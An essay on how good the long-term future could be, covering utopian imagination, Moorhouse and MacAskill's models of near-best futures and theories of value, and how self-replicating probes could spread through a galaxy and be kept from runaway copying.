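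Many people evidently don't count ageing among the plain faults of the present. Few would hesitate to abolish cancer, but most of the Americans in Pew's 2013 survey said they would refuse treatments to slow ageing. So although Case A removes one thing and keeps everything else, it may not belong at the cautious end of the range. Case B doesn't fit on the range at all, because it need not include any human life that a reader could imagine living.

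### Toothache and bananas

George Orwell had made a similar complaint in a 1943 essay for *Tribune*, published under the name John Freeman. He thought people could describe happiness, and perhaps even imagine it, only by contrast with something worse. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because they have enough to eat for once. Overworked and poor people imagined heaven as endless rest in a city paved with gold. Medieval songs about spring were cheerful because spring meant fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. Orwell compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. They try to make permanent a relief that was valuable because it was temporary.

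Orwell was right that relief fades, but a benefit can be large even when people no longer notice it. Few parents in rich countries feel daily delight that their children will probably survive to adulthood, yet their lives are far better than those of parents who buried half their children. The man with toothache has good reason to go to the dentist even if he is wrong about what happiness consists in. Orwell didn't conclude that improvement was pointless either. He thought socialists should aim at human brotherhood, whether or not happiness followed, and not try to describe the result in detail.

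The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws almost the opposite lesson from how limited utopian writing is. He worries that the familiar pictures are too small, and suggests that the best possible future may be as different from a repaired present as being awake is from being asleep. He borrows an example from Bostrom, who imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans. The apes might have correctly listed unlimited bananas as an advantage, but they would have missed music, science and nearly everything else that people now value.

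Carlsmith starts from the best moments of people's lives, such as those of great love or beauty, to avoid an empty promise of something wonderful and indescribable. These moments show that experience can be at least that good, and he argues that they are unlikely to be the limit. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, far below what physics allows, and fairly small differences between brains already separate mice from people.

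The evidence gets weaker at each step of this argument. A wonderful afternoon shows that such an afternoon is possible, but not that a life could consist of them, since it may be wonderful partly by contrast with ordinary days, as Orwell would say. The step from bigger brains to better lives is weaker still, because although a larger mind could have more intense experiences or understand more, nobody knows how its wellbeing would grow with its size. Carlsmith sees a version of this difficulty. He thinks that if he is wrong, it is most likely because human values are too small for such a future to matter much more to us, rather than because better minds are physically impossible.

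We also take the human point of view for granted when we judge the apes' debate. We think they would have gained a great deal, but an ape that cared only about food and company could reply that Beethoven was no use to it. Carlsmith answers that people who understood the best future would recognise in it what they already love, which would make reaching it more like a child growing up than like a change of species. This hope is attractive, but he has no independent evidence for it.

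### What the habit is evidence for

People's readiness to imagine improvements is weak evidence that the future will be good, since people often gave the improvements no chance of happening, and Molouki's students expected progress that mostly didn't come. Nor does the habit show how much room for improvement is left. Mastroianni and Ludwin-Peery suspect that it helps explain why people get used to good fortune, as when someone who moves from a cramped flat to a house starts to imagine a hot tub. If so, people in an excellent world would keep thinking of ways to improve it.

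The opposite inference is that if nobody can describe anything much better than a repaired present, nothing much better is possible. How far the evidence supports this depends on how likely we would be to see the same failure if something much better were possible:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(failure | much better is possible) / P(failure | it isn't)

Suppose we start with even odds that something much better is possible, and that writers would fail with a probability of 95 per cent if it is and 99 per cent if it isn't. Their failure then lowers the chance that it is possible only from 50 to 49 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but the two probabilities of failure should be close, because Karnofsky's three problems would spoil descriptions of good and mediocre worlds alike. The survey scores don't change this result much, because respondents were judging a paragraph, and a paragraph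 about the present might have put off most people living 1,000 years ago.

Orwell's examples support this too. Most people in rich countries now have the fresh meat in winter that medieval singers longed for. They can also hear an orchestra at home whenever they like, which no one then thought to wish for. But no one then imagined nuclear weapons either. The limits of imagination hide dangers as well as goods, so they are a reason to be less certain about how good or bad the far future will be, not to expect the best.

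Karnofsky's practical answer is to improve the world in small steps rather than choose a utopia in advance. He points out that someone from 300 years ago would find much of modern life horrifying, but might have accepted it after living through each change. Yet, as with the unaging woman who approves each change in her character, people can accept every step and still reach a bad outcome.

He also describes a world that tries to deal with this. Its citizens begin in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to the repaired present, the world of pure pleasure and the two worlds in between. They can arrange to come back, for instance after ten years, and choose again. This would protect people who had made a mistake and could still recognise it. It would do less for someone who, after ten years of pure pleasure, could no longer see why anyone would leave.

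## How much of the possible value would an improved present contain?

People most readily imagine a good future as the present with its problems fixed, but such a future might still fall far short of the best possible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill examine this possibility in *No Easy Eutopia*, using the example of a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy. People there can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

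This future is far better than case A, which removes ageing but keeps today's wars, poverty and factory farms. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it may still contain only a tiny fraction of the value humanity could achieve, although many people would think it about as good as a future could be.

### What the percentages mean

They measure value on a scale where near-term extinction, with no worthwhile successor to humanity, is 0 and a "best feasible future" is 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile, so only one in 10,000 of the ways things could go would be better. A near-best future, or "eutopia", is worth at least 0.9 on this scale, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5.

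Gambles fix the values in between. Suppose a gamble leads to the best feasible future with probability *p* and to extinction otherwise. The value of a future *F* is whatever *p* makes the gamble exactly as good as having *F* for certain:

*v*(*F*) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

Common-sense utopia is therefore mostly great only if having it for certain is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This test is about which prospect to hope for, so someone could think the coin toss more valuable and still think it very wrong to stake everyone's lives on it.

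In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (username finm) report that their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction in a few hundred years. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), reports a similar intuition about a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of a better future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction in the near term.

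Turning down the 10 per cent chance implies only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1, and turning down the 0.1 per cent chance only that it is worth more than 0.001. To count as mostly great, it would have to be at least as good as the coin toss. The 0.1 per cent gamble also risks near-term extinction, which would kill everyone now alive, and it is hard to keep the horror of that from affecting a judgement about value.

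A future's score on this scale also depends on the scorer's attitude to risk, so two people can agree about how much wellbeing each future contains and still give different scores. Suppose the best feasible future contains ten times as much wellbeing as common-sense utopia. Someone who is neutral about risk would put common-sense utopia at 0.1. A risk-averse person who thinks value rises with the square root of wellbeing would put it at √0.1, or about 0.32.

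### Flaws that nobody would complain about

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the intuition in favour of common-sense utopia is mistaken, partly because a society can have enormous flaws that its members don't notice. Slavery and the subjection of women seemed normal for much of history, sometimes even to the victims. Today, people with many different moral outlooks condemn the world for different reasons. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists to the loss of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. If even one of these groups is right, most other people are overlooking a very large flaw.

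Several flaws could survive in a rich future where everyone is content. The most obvious is small scale. Common-sense utopia could fit inside one solar system, and there are about 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. If additional happy lives make the world better, a society that stays small gives up almost everything, but nobody in it misses the people who were never born. (Whether that is a good reason to use more of space is a separate dispute.)

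People might also treat digital minds badly without being cruel to them. If people owned these minds the way they now own software, the minds might suffer very little but still have much worse lives than they could have had. Owning them might be wrong regardless of how they felt. People could make the opposite mistake by giving digital minds the vote. If the minds multiplied quickly, they would soon outvote everyone else, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard this as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

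A civilisation could also lose much of the possible value by acting on the wrong theory of wellbeing. Filling space with happiness machines would be a disaster if objective-list theorists are right, while filling it with scholars, friends and artists would waste most of its potential if hedonists are right. A civilisation might also work out which kind of life has the most wellbeing and copy it everywhere. Each copy would be glad to exist, but if variety matters, most of the possible value would be missing.

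Impatience could lead to just as large a loss. If people cared 2 per cent less about each year than about the one before, they would give up half a unit of value in every year from 250 years' time onwards to gain one extra unit now. Over a million years, the loss would come to nearly 500,000 units.

Only some of these flaws threaten common-sense utopia itself. It is described as having many cultures and very little digital suffering, so sameness is a greater danger to other rich futures. It might still lack things that are harder to notice, such as people who could have existed or kinds of life that nobody has tried. Whether something counts as a flaw also depends on disputed views, so avoiding one flaw may mean introducing another. The list shows how much people could lose by being wrong about ethics, without establishing that they would be wrong.

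### Multiplying and adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety:

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ.

Each factor is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product of those scores is only 0.02.

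Each of the five independent factors averages ½, so the mean value of a future is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. The best feasible future, defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, scores 0.64. A mostly-great future needs at least half of that, 0.32, and only about one future in 160 reaches it.

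The table gives results for other numbers of factors. The last column uses the average of the same random numbers instead of their product. A future again counts as mostly great if it scores at least half as much as the future at the 99.99th percentile.

| Number of factors | Mean product | Product in the best feasible future | Mostly great, if factors multiply | Mostly great, if factors are averaged |
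|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% | 51% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.92 | 4.4% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% | 84% |

With ten factors, mostly-great futures are about a thousand times as common when the factors are averaged as when they are multiplied. Adding more factors makes these futures rarer under multiplication and more common under averaging. Great futures are therefore scarce in the model almost entirely because it multiplies the factors.

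A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether much of the value might lie in the best 0.01 per cent of futures. In this model, these account for only about 1.5 per cent of the expected value, even with ten factors (the bottom row). But the "best feasible" future with ten factors scores just 0.11 out of a possible 1, so a still rarer one could be worth up to nine times as much.

To support multiplying the factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the value of the future to personal wealth, which seems to depend on many advantages that multiply one another. They also suggest that someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in wellbeing to someone with an ordinary life than to someone with an excellent one. This is plausible, but a factor near zero would make the whole product nearly zero, and few people think a life with chronic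 pain is worth almost nothing.

Multiplication is most convincing for scale and quality, because on the total view a population's value is the number of lives times their average wellbeing. It is less convincing for variety, because it would make a galaxy of identical happy people worthless. That would be a strange conclusion, even though such a galaxy might be worth much less than a varied one.

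The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful, because a wise and fair society would probably get several things right at once. If all five factors always had the same value, the mean would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great instead of 0.6 per cent. Moorhouse notes in the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary that correlation can greatly raise the expected value of the future without improving any factor on average. But some factors may conflict, as freedom and the prevention of suffering sometimes do, and that would lower the mean.

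The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. A civilisation could fill space with suffering animals or mistreated digital minds, but the model multiplies five factors between 0 and 1, so it can't give such a future a negative value. If one factor ran from −1 to 1, the mean would fall to zero and half of all futures would be worse than extinction. If two factors could go negative, two negative scores would multiply to a positive one, and misery combined with oppression would wrongly count as good. Moorhouse wrote in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unimportant.

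### Is a better future worth more effort than a safer one?

*No Easy Eutopia* is in the same series as *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much attention as ensuring its survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the futures in which it survives would on average be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of extinction would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of 90 per cent), or 36 times as much.

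Both of these are complete solutions, and neither is available. In a fairer comparison, raising the average from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as ending all risk of extinction. MacAskill admits that improving the future is probably harder than preventing extinction, and that this is the strongest argument against his view.

The percentages could still affect real decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without this government is worth 1 when humanity survives and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is 0.99, compared with a certain 0.95 under the government. Creating the government would therefore be the worse choice, even though it would save lives.

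Carl Shulman, commenting on the summary by MacAskill and finm, raises a problem for anyone who wants to improve a very fragile future. If value depends on many factors, fixing one leaves the others wrong. In the five-factor model, making one factor perfect doubles the mean from about 0.03 to about 0.06. With a hundred factors, it doubles a number with thirty zeros after the decimal point. Shulman concludes that there is more to gain from preventing a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, in worlds where people reliably get things right.

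MacAskill replied that it matters a lot whether there are five factors or a hundred, and that people might be able to improve several at once. He agreed that worlds in which people come to hold good values deserve more attention. The toy model is more useful for clarifying this disagreement than for estimating how good the future will be.

### If value grows with resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't rely on the model. They ask how the greatest value a civilisation could create depends on the resources it controls. They call a moral view "easygoing" if many futures come close to the best feasible one by its standard, and "fussy" if very few do.

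On a linear view, such as the total view of population ethics, twice the resources used equally well create twice the value. A perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would then achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, in one solar system, would achieve far less.

Even if the civilisation used all the resources, it would also have to use them well. If it used 80 per cent of everything it could reach, and got 60 per cent as much value from each unit as the best possible use would give, it would achieve 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of the possible value, just short of being mostly great.

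Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most uses of resources to do much worse than 60 per cent, because the best things are often far better than merely good ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that he was probably exaggerating. In a survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey measured intensity, which is not the same as value, and it can't show what minds very different from ours might feel. Still, a galaxy could be used in so many ways that it would be surprising if a large share of them came close to the best.

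Linear views are therefore fussy. But they also imply that a tiny chance of a perfect universe, and extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find that fanatical, which is a reason to doubt that value grows linearly.

### If value has a ceiling

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of bounded total utilitarianism:

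*V* = *f*(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ),

where each *w* is one individual's wellbeing, and *f* is a function that always rises but never passes a ceiling. If the ceiling is low enough, common-sense utopia may already be halfway there.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy too. Suppose common-sense utopia contains 1 unit of wellbeing, the best future humanity could achieve contains 1,000, and a universe with *x* units has a value of *x*/(1 + *x*). If humanity is alone in the universe, common-sense utopia is worth 0.5 and the best future 0.999, so common-sense utopia is mostly great. But if distant civilisations already have a million units, the curve is almost straight over the range that humanity can affect, and common-sense utopia adds only about 0.1 per cent as much value as the best future would. They think a ceiling on the universe's total value makes little practical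 difference, because the universe may be infinite and is probably full of other civilisations.

Their argument does not apply to every curve. With *f*(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*), each extra unit halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, so common-sense utopia achieves half of the best possible improvement no matter what exists elsewhere. But this curve gives bad outcomes extreme weight. With nobody else in the universe, a future ten units below zero is worth −1,023, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would outweigh a 99.9 per cent chance of the best future.

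Another option is to put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, and ignore the rest of the universe. This can lead to odd preferences. Suppose the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. One action adds 5 in both cases, which makes the total 5 or 15. Another adds 16 in the first case and subtracts 4 in the second, which makes the total 16 or 6. The second action is clearly better, since an equal chance of 6 or 16 is better than an equal chance of 5 or 15. But someone who puts a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution would choose the first, because to them adding 16 may be hardly better than adding 5, while subtracting 4 is much worse.

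Someone who accepts this must still decide how to combine good and bad. If they apply one limit to the good and another to the bad, then add the results, tiny amounts of bad become very important. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. If a common-sense utopia around one star takes us halfway to the upper limit, an equal amount of badness around one star takes us halfway to the lower limit. That would cancel half the value of the whole civilisation, even if things went perfectly around every other star.

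If a view applies a single ceiling to the total of good minus bad, one bad star system hardly matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept such a view as easygoing only if the ceiling is also low and applies to the difference humanity makes. They think this kind of view has strange results. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced a vast number of happy galaxies, the total would be zero, and adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great. And if there is no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can make early extinction look preferable.

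In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, a reader named OscarD suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a factor that rises with population size but levels off. One more happy star system would then barely change the result, so there would be no sudden jump. MacAskill pointed out that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a simple version of this view, and said that it too would probably favour early extinction.

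The objections to easygoing views are serious, but linear views also face a serious objection. They can imply that a one-in-a-thousand chance of paradise is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone may be more confident that this is false than they are in any principle for adding up value, and they could reasonably reject linear views without yet having a good alternative.

Someone who can't decide between the views might average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with one unbounded view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and two bounded views, on which it is worth 0.8. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. If it matters 100 times as much on the unbounded view, the average falls to about 0.016. Moorhouse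 and MacAskill cautiously favour methods that give the unbounded view more influence. The danger is that a theory can dominate the average just because the stakes are enormous if it is true.

### Value for the people who exist

Linear and bounded views both count possible future people as a reason to prefer one outcome to another. But some philosophers think that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that nobody is worse off for never having existed. On this view, common-sense utopia could easily count as near-best, because it might be nearly as good for people alive today as any future could be. Billions of extra galaxies full of strangers would add little for them, and a gamble that risked near-term extinction could kill them.

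The view's weakness appears when two futures contain entirely different people. Even if one is full of wonderful lives and the other of lives barely worth living, neither is worse for anyone, because nobody exists in both. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It affects nearly every judgement about the year 5000, unless people stop ageing. In case A, about 23 per cent of those now alive would still be alive then, so someone who cares only about existing people would have a reason to care what that year is like.

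Moorhouse describes a less extreme position in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. Someone might need only their own part of the universe to go as they wish, as long as nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. They could consider the future great even if strangers with very different values controlled almost all of it. Moorhouse thinks such positions are coherent, though less secure than they first appear.

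He also warns that the percentages can give too gloomy an impression. The joy, freedom and discovery in a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would still be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. He is right, and this makes the gamble harder to accept, because anyone who values common-sense utopia at a hundred-thousandth must prefer a one-in-50,000 chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, to having all that joy for certain.

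## How would self-replicating machines spread through a galaxy?

If value grows in proportion to resources, almost all the value humanity could create lies outside the solar system. Launching every spacecraft from Earth would be a slow and very expensive way to reach those resources. Self-replicating machines would build more machines wherever they arrived, so people on Earth would pay for only the first few. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines, and Arthur Burks published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

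### A machine that copies itself

A machine that builds its own copy from a plan seems to need a plan that includes the plan, which would have to include a plan of that plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description in two ways. His scheme has four parts:

- a constructor (*A*), which builds any machine whose description it receives
- a copier (*B*), which duplicates a description without interpreting it
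- a controller (*C*), which runs the other two in the right order
- a stored description of *A*, *B* and *C*, but not of itself

The constructor reads the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which can now replicate itself the same way. Cells also use their DNA in these two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their daughter cells.

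*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes von Neumann's simplest worked example of a self-replicating machine, a box of 80 by 400 squares on a grid, with a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the instructions. The box only has to organise the inert squares around it, but a real probe has to find and refine its materials, so most of the difficulty lies in mining and manufacturing.

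### Arrive, mine, build, launch

In 1980, the American physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the whole galaxy by sending von Neumann's machine to a nearby star, where it would build several copies and send them on. That same year, Freitas estimated how much such a probe might weigh and how long it would need. His probe, REPRO, was a much larger version of Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed starship, and would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, about 94 per cent of it fusion fuel.

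On a first trip to Barnard's star, REPRO would accelerate for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years and brake for another four. It would then orbit a small moon of a planet like Jupiter and land a 443-tonne package of robots and equipment, which Freitas called the seed. Some robots would dig and refine the moon's ore. Others would float in the planet's atmosphere like hot-air balloons and collect helium-3 and deuterium for fuel.

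For the first 500 years, the seed would build only more machinery, growing at 1.3 per cent a year into a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory would spend the next 500 years building one new ship, processing nearly four tonnes of ore a second. Freitas calculated that without the factory, the seed would need about 390,000 years to build the ship. Once finished, the new ship would leave with its own seed and set of plans.

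No machine has turned raw rock into a complete working copy of itself. By 1980, according to Freitas, researchers had made simple devices that could reproduce in specially prepared surroundings. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a NASA summer study, included a paper design for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, reports that his group had 3D-printed electric motors but not yet the active parts of a computer.

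Engineers and scientists disagree about how far off self-replicating probes are. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considered them well beyond present abilities. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, expects the technology in the near term, while Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, is more sceptical. Printing motors is real progress, but a computer chip needs far purer materials and finer work than a motor.

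### From doubling to a moving front

If every probe builds one copy per cycle and both keep replicating, the number of probes doubles each cycle. One probe becomes 69 billion after 36 doublings and 137 billion after 37, more than the 100 billion or so stars in the Milky Way. At Freitas's pace of about 1,050 years a cycle, 37 doublings would take roughly 39,000 years.

The probes could not spread that fast. In 39,000 years, a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light can travel at most 3,900 light years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Probes near the middle of the settled region soon run out of empty stars, so the region grows only at its edge. Once it fills the thickness of the galaxy's disc, the number of settled stars rises roughly with the square of the time. A disc has to become 41 per cent wider to double its area, so a region that took a million years to reach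 its present size would need another 410,000 years to double its area.

The speed of the front also depends on how long the probes stop. If they fly at speed *v*, travel a distance *d* between stars and spend a time *T* building at each stop, the front moves at

*u* = *d*/(*d*/*v* + *T*).

The table applies this to a straight journey across the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Distance between stops | Time at each stop | Speed of the front (share of light speed) | Time to cross the galaxy |
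|---|---|---|---|
| No stops | None | 10% | 1 million years |
| 10 light years | 10 years | 9.1% | 1.1 million years |
| 10 light years | 500 years | 1.7% | 6 million years |
| 10 light years | 1,000 years | 0.9% | 11 million years |
| 100 light years | 1,000 years | 5% | 2 million years |

Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) explains that Ellery assumes copying takes a few years at most, so flying takes up most of the time and crossing the galaxy takes about a million years. With Freitas's factories and short hops, building takes ten times as long as flying. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calculates that slower ships, travelling at 1 per cent of light speed, would need 10 million years for the flight alone.

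Published estimates of the time needed to fill the galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011). Even the longest is about 3 per cent of the galaxy's age. Probes that can't copy themselves are much slower. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) cites a simulation in which eight such probes, each carrying eight smaller probes, took 292 million years to explore 4 per cent of the galaxy.

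Probes could spread through a galaxy without carrying any people, leaving unattended factories in billions of systems. Ellery expects probes to scout ahead of much slower ships with human passengers. Wiley thinks that a civilisation of computerised minds could travel in the probes themselves, in which case exploration and settlement would happen together and those billions of systems would be inhabited.

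### Would anyone dare to launch one?

The astrophysicist Michael Hart and then Tipler argued that if other civilisations had ever arisen in our galaxy, their ships or probes should have reached us by now. They concluded that none had arisen. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a fault might remove the limits on copying or turn the probes against their makers.

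As Ellery reports their argument, unchecked copying would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, over something like a million years, and produce about 10⁴⁷ probes. The galaxy doesn't contain enough matter for that many probes of any useful size. Its ordinary matter amounts to something like 10⁴¹ kilograms, or about a milligram per probe. Most of that matter is also hydrogen and helium inside stars, whereas REPRO without its fuel is about two-thirds aluminium. Copying would therefore threaten moons and asteroids long before it threatened stars. The calculation is best read as showing how quickly doubling outruns any supply of material.

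Tipler had already conceded in his original paper that probes might mutate. According to Wiley, he answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build in restrictions so deep that any mutated probe could not reproduce.

The restrictions would have to be extremely reliable. If each act of copying has a chance *p* of producing a runaway probe, the chance of at least one runaway in *N* copies is

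1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−*pN*).

For 100 billion copies, keeping this below 1 per cent requires *p* to be no more than about one in 10 trillion.

Wiley thinks self-replicating probes could be kept from multiplying out of control. A human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the number of probe copies needed to fill the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. Wiley infers that the risk of a runaway somewhere in the galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer, or less with good engineering. But this assumes that even the first probes would be at least as well protected, per copy, as human cells. Those protections evolved over hundreds of millions of years, during which countless animals died because their protections failed. Probe designers would have to do as well without releasing many failed probes first. A runaway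 probe could also travel to another star, whereas a cancer dies with its host.

Sagan and Newman's conclusion is the weaker part of their argument because it holds only if every civilisation is cautious, though they may have been right about what a cautious civilisation would do.

### Mistakes in the plans and in the workshop

A new probe can inherit damaged plans, or its parts can be badly made even when the plans are perfect. Freitas dealt with the first problem by giving each probe six separate memory stores, each holding the full plans in about 9 trillion bits. The probe's computers would read two stores and check a third if the two differed.

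Suppose each bit in each store has an independent chance *q* of being wrong. An error survives the vote only if at least two of the three stores have the same bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3*q*². If *q* is one in a billion, a single store contains about 9,000 errors, but with voting the chance of even one error is about 1 in 37,000. Among 100 billion ships, about 2.7 million would still have a fault in their plans, though most faults would be harmless or would stop the ship from working. A majority vote among five stores would reduce the expected number of ships with faulty plans in the entire galaxy to about 0.009.

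Voting therefore protects very well against random damage, but not against a mistake in the original design, which every store would preserve, or against anything that damages the stores in the same way.

Kowald's concern is that badly made parts can build up even if the machine's digital instructions never change. A machine that cuts slightly inaccurately makes a worse cutting machine, which makes a worse one still. Living cells face the same danger, because the structures that make proteins are themselves partly made of protein. Their error rate stabilizes if accuracy is above a critical level, but otherwise each generation is worse than the last until the system fails.

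To illustrate the second case, Kowald supposes that each generation of probes works only 95 per cent as well as the one before. After *n* generations, the quality *S* and the time *T* in years needed to build the next probe are

*S*(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ and *T*(*n*) = 425/(*S*(*n*) − 0.1).

Copying stops when quality falls to 10 per cent, at about the 45th generation. If stars are 5 light years apart and ships travel at 1 per cent of light speed, the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, take another 114,000 years to cover the next 100, and never get beyond 225 light years. Perfect copies would have reached 225 light years in 45,000 years.

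Kowald accepts that engineers could avoid this by making more accurate probes, but doubts that they would want to. Extra accuracy requires more inspection, more rejected parts and heavier equipment, which all slow copying. The benefits of visiting distant stars would also arrive long after everyone who paid for the project had died. Stopping ageing would make little difference, because people in case A would live for about 2,000 years on average, while even perfect probes of Kowald's kind would need 40,000 years to travel 200 light years.

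This plausibly explains why many civilisations would build poor probes, but a single one that cared about the distant future could build good ones. Ellery replies that precise measurement and calibration can maintain quality from one generation to the next. A probe could calibrate its instruments without relying on its parent's, by checking them against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same near every star and doesn't change over time.

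Expansion can also continue if some copies fail. Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examined the claim that probes must fail after some number of generations. Ellery cites this paper for the point that expansion continues as long as copying outpaces failure. If each probe makes two copies and each copy works with probability *s* above one half, the chance that the line dies out is ((1 − *s*)/*s*)². That is 44 per cent if *s* is 0.6 and 1.2 per cent if *s* is 0.9. A steady failure rate may only slow the spread, whereas Kowald's probes stop because their failures get worse.

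### Counting the generations

Some designers would want the copying to stop. Ellery proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Each machine would carry a physical strip of blank memory cells and remove one cell before every round of copying. Its offspring would inherit the shortened strip, and copying would end when no cells remained.

If each machine makes two copies per round and also survives, the population triples. Thirteen rounds then give about 1.6 million machines, and 24 give 282 billion, enough for every star in the galaxy. (Ellery's figure of 424 billion adds together the populations after every round, so it counts surviving machines repeatedly.)

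With a limit of 24 rounds and hops of 10 light years, the furthest probe would be only 240 light years from home when its counter ran out. Crossing 100,000 light years in 24 hops would require hops of more than 4,000 light years each. Crossing that distance in hops of 10 light years would take about 10,000 generations, and a counter that allowed 10,000 triplings would hardly limit the number of probes. A generation limit works well for a factory on the Moon or a survey of nearby stars, but a galaxy-wide project would also need a rule such as never copying in a system that already has a probe.

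The counter can fail too. Allowing two copies per round requires a second counter, and Ellery warns that a fault in it could cause runaway copying, much as cancer cells escape their normal limits. As a last resort, he suggests a stored computer virus that would disable the machine's neural networks if it began a third copy. *To evolve or not to evolve*, an earlier paper by Ellery and Eiben, proposes error-correcting codes and a kill switch that works by withholding scarce metals. The kill switch would not stop probes that mine their own supplies light years away.

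The people at home could still send new instructions. If the front moves at a tenth of light speed, a radio message sent 900 years after the launch would reach the leading probes 100 years later. The message would help only if the faulty probes were still receiving messages.

### Beyond one galaxy

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) extends this reasoning to the rest of the universe and asks how rare self-spreading technology must be if it has not already taken over most galaxies. His model has three adjustable quantities: the rate *λ* at which an average galaxy produces such technology, the constant speed *u* at which it spreads, and the earliest time it can appear. He assumes that the technology takes over its home galaxy at once and then spreads outwards in every direction. In the model, every galaxy it reaches changes permanently and produces no more observers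 like us.

In a universe that did not expand, the share of galaxies taken over after a time *T* would be

*f* = 1 − exp[−*λT* − (π/3)*nλu*³*T*⁴],

where *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term in the exponent covers galaxies that produce the technology themselves, and the second covers those it reaches from elsewhere. Kipping's full calculation includes the expansion of the universe, which holds the fronts back.

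| Speed of the front | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Share of galaxies that must produce it for half to be taken over by now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million |
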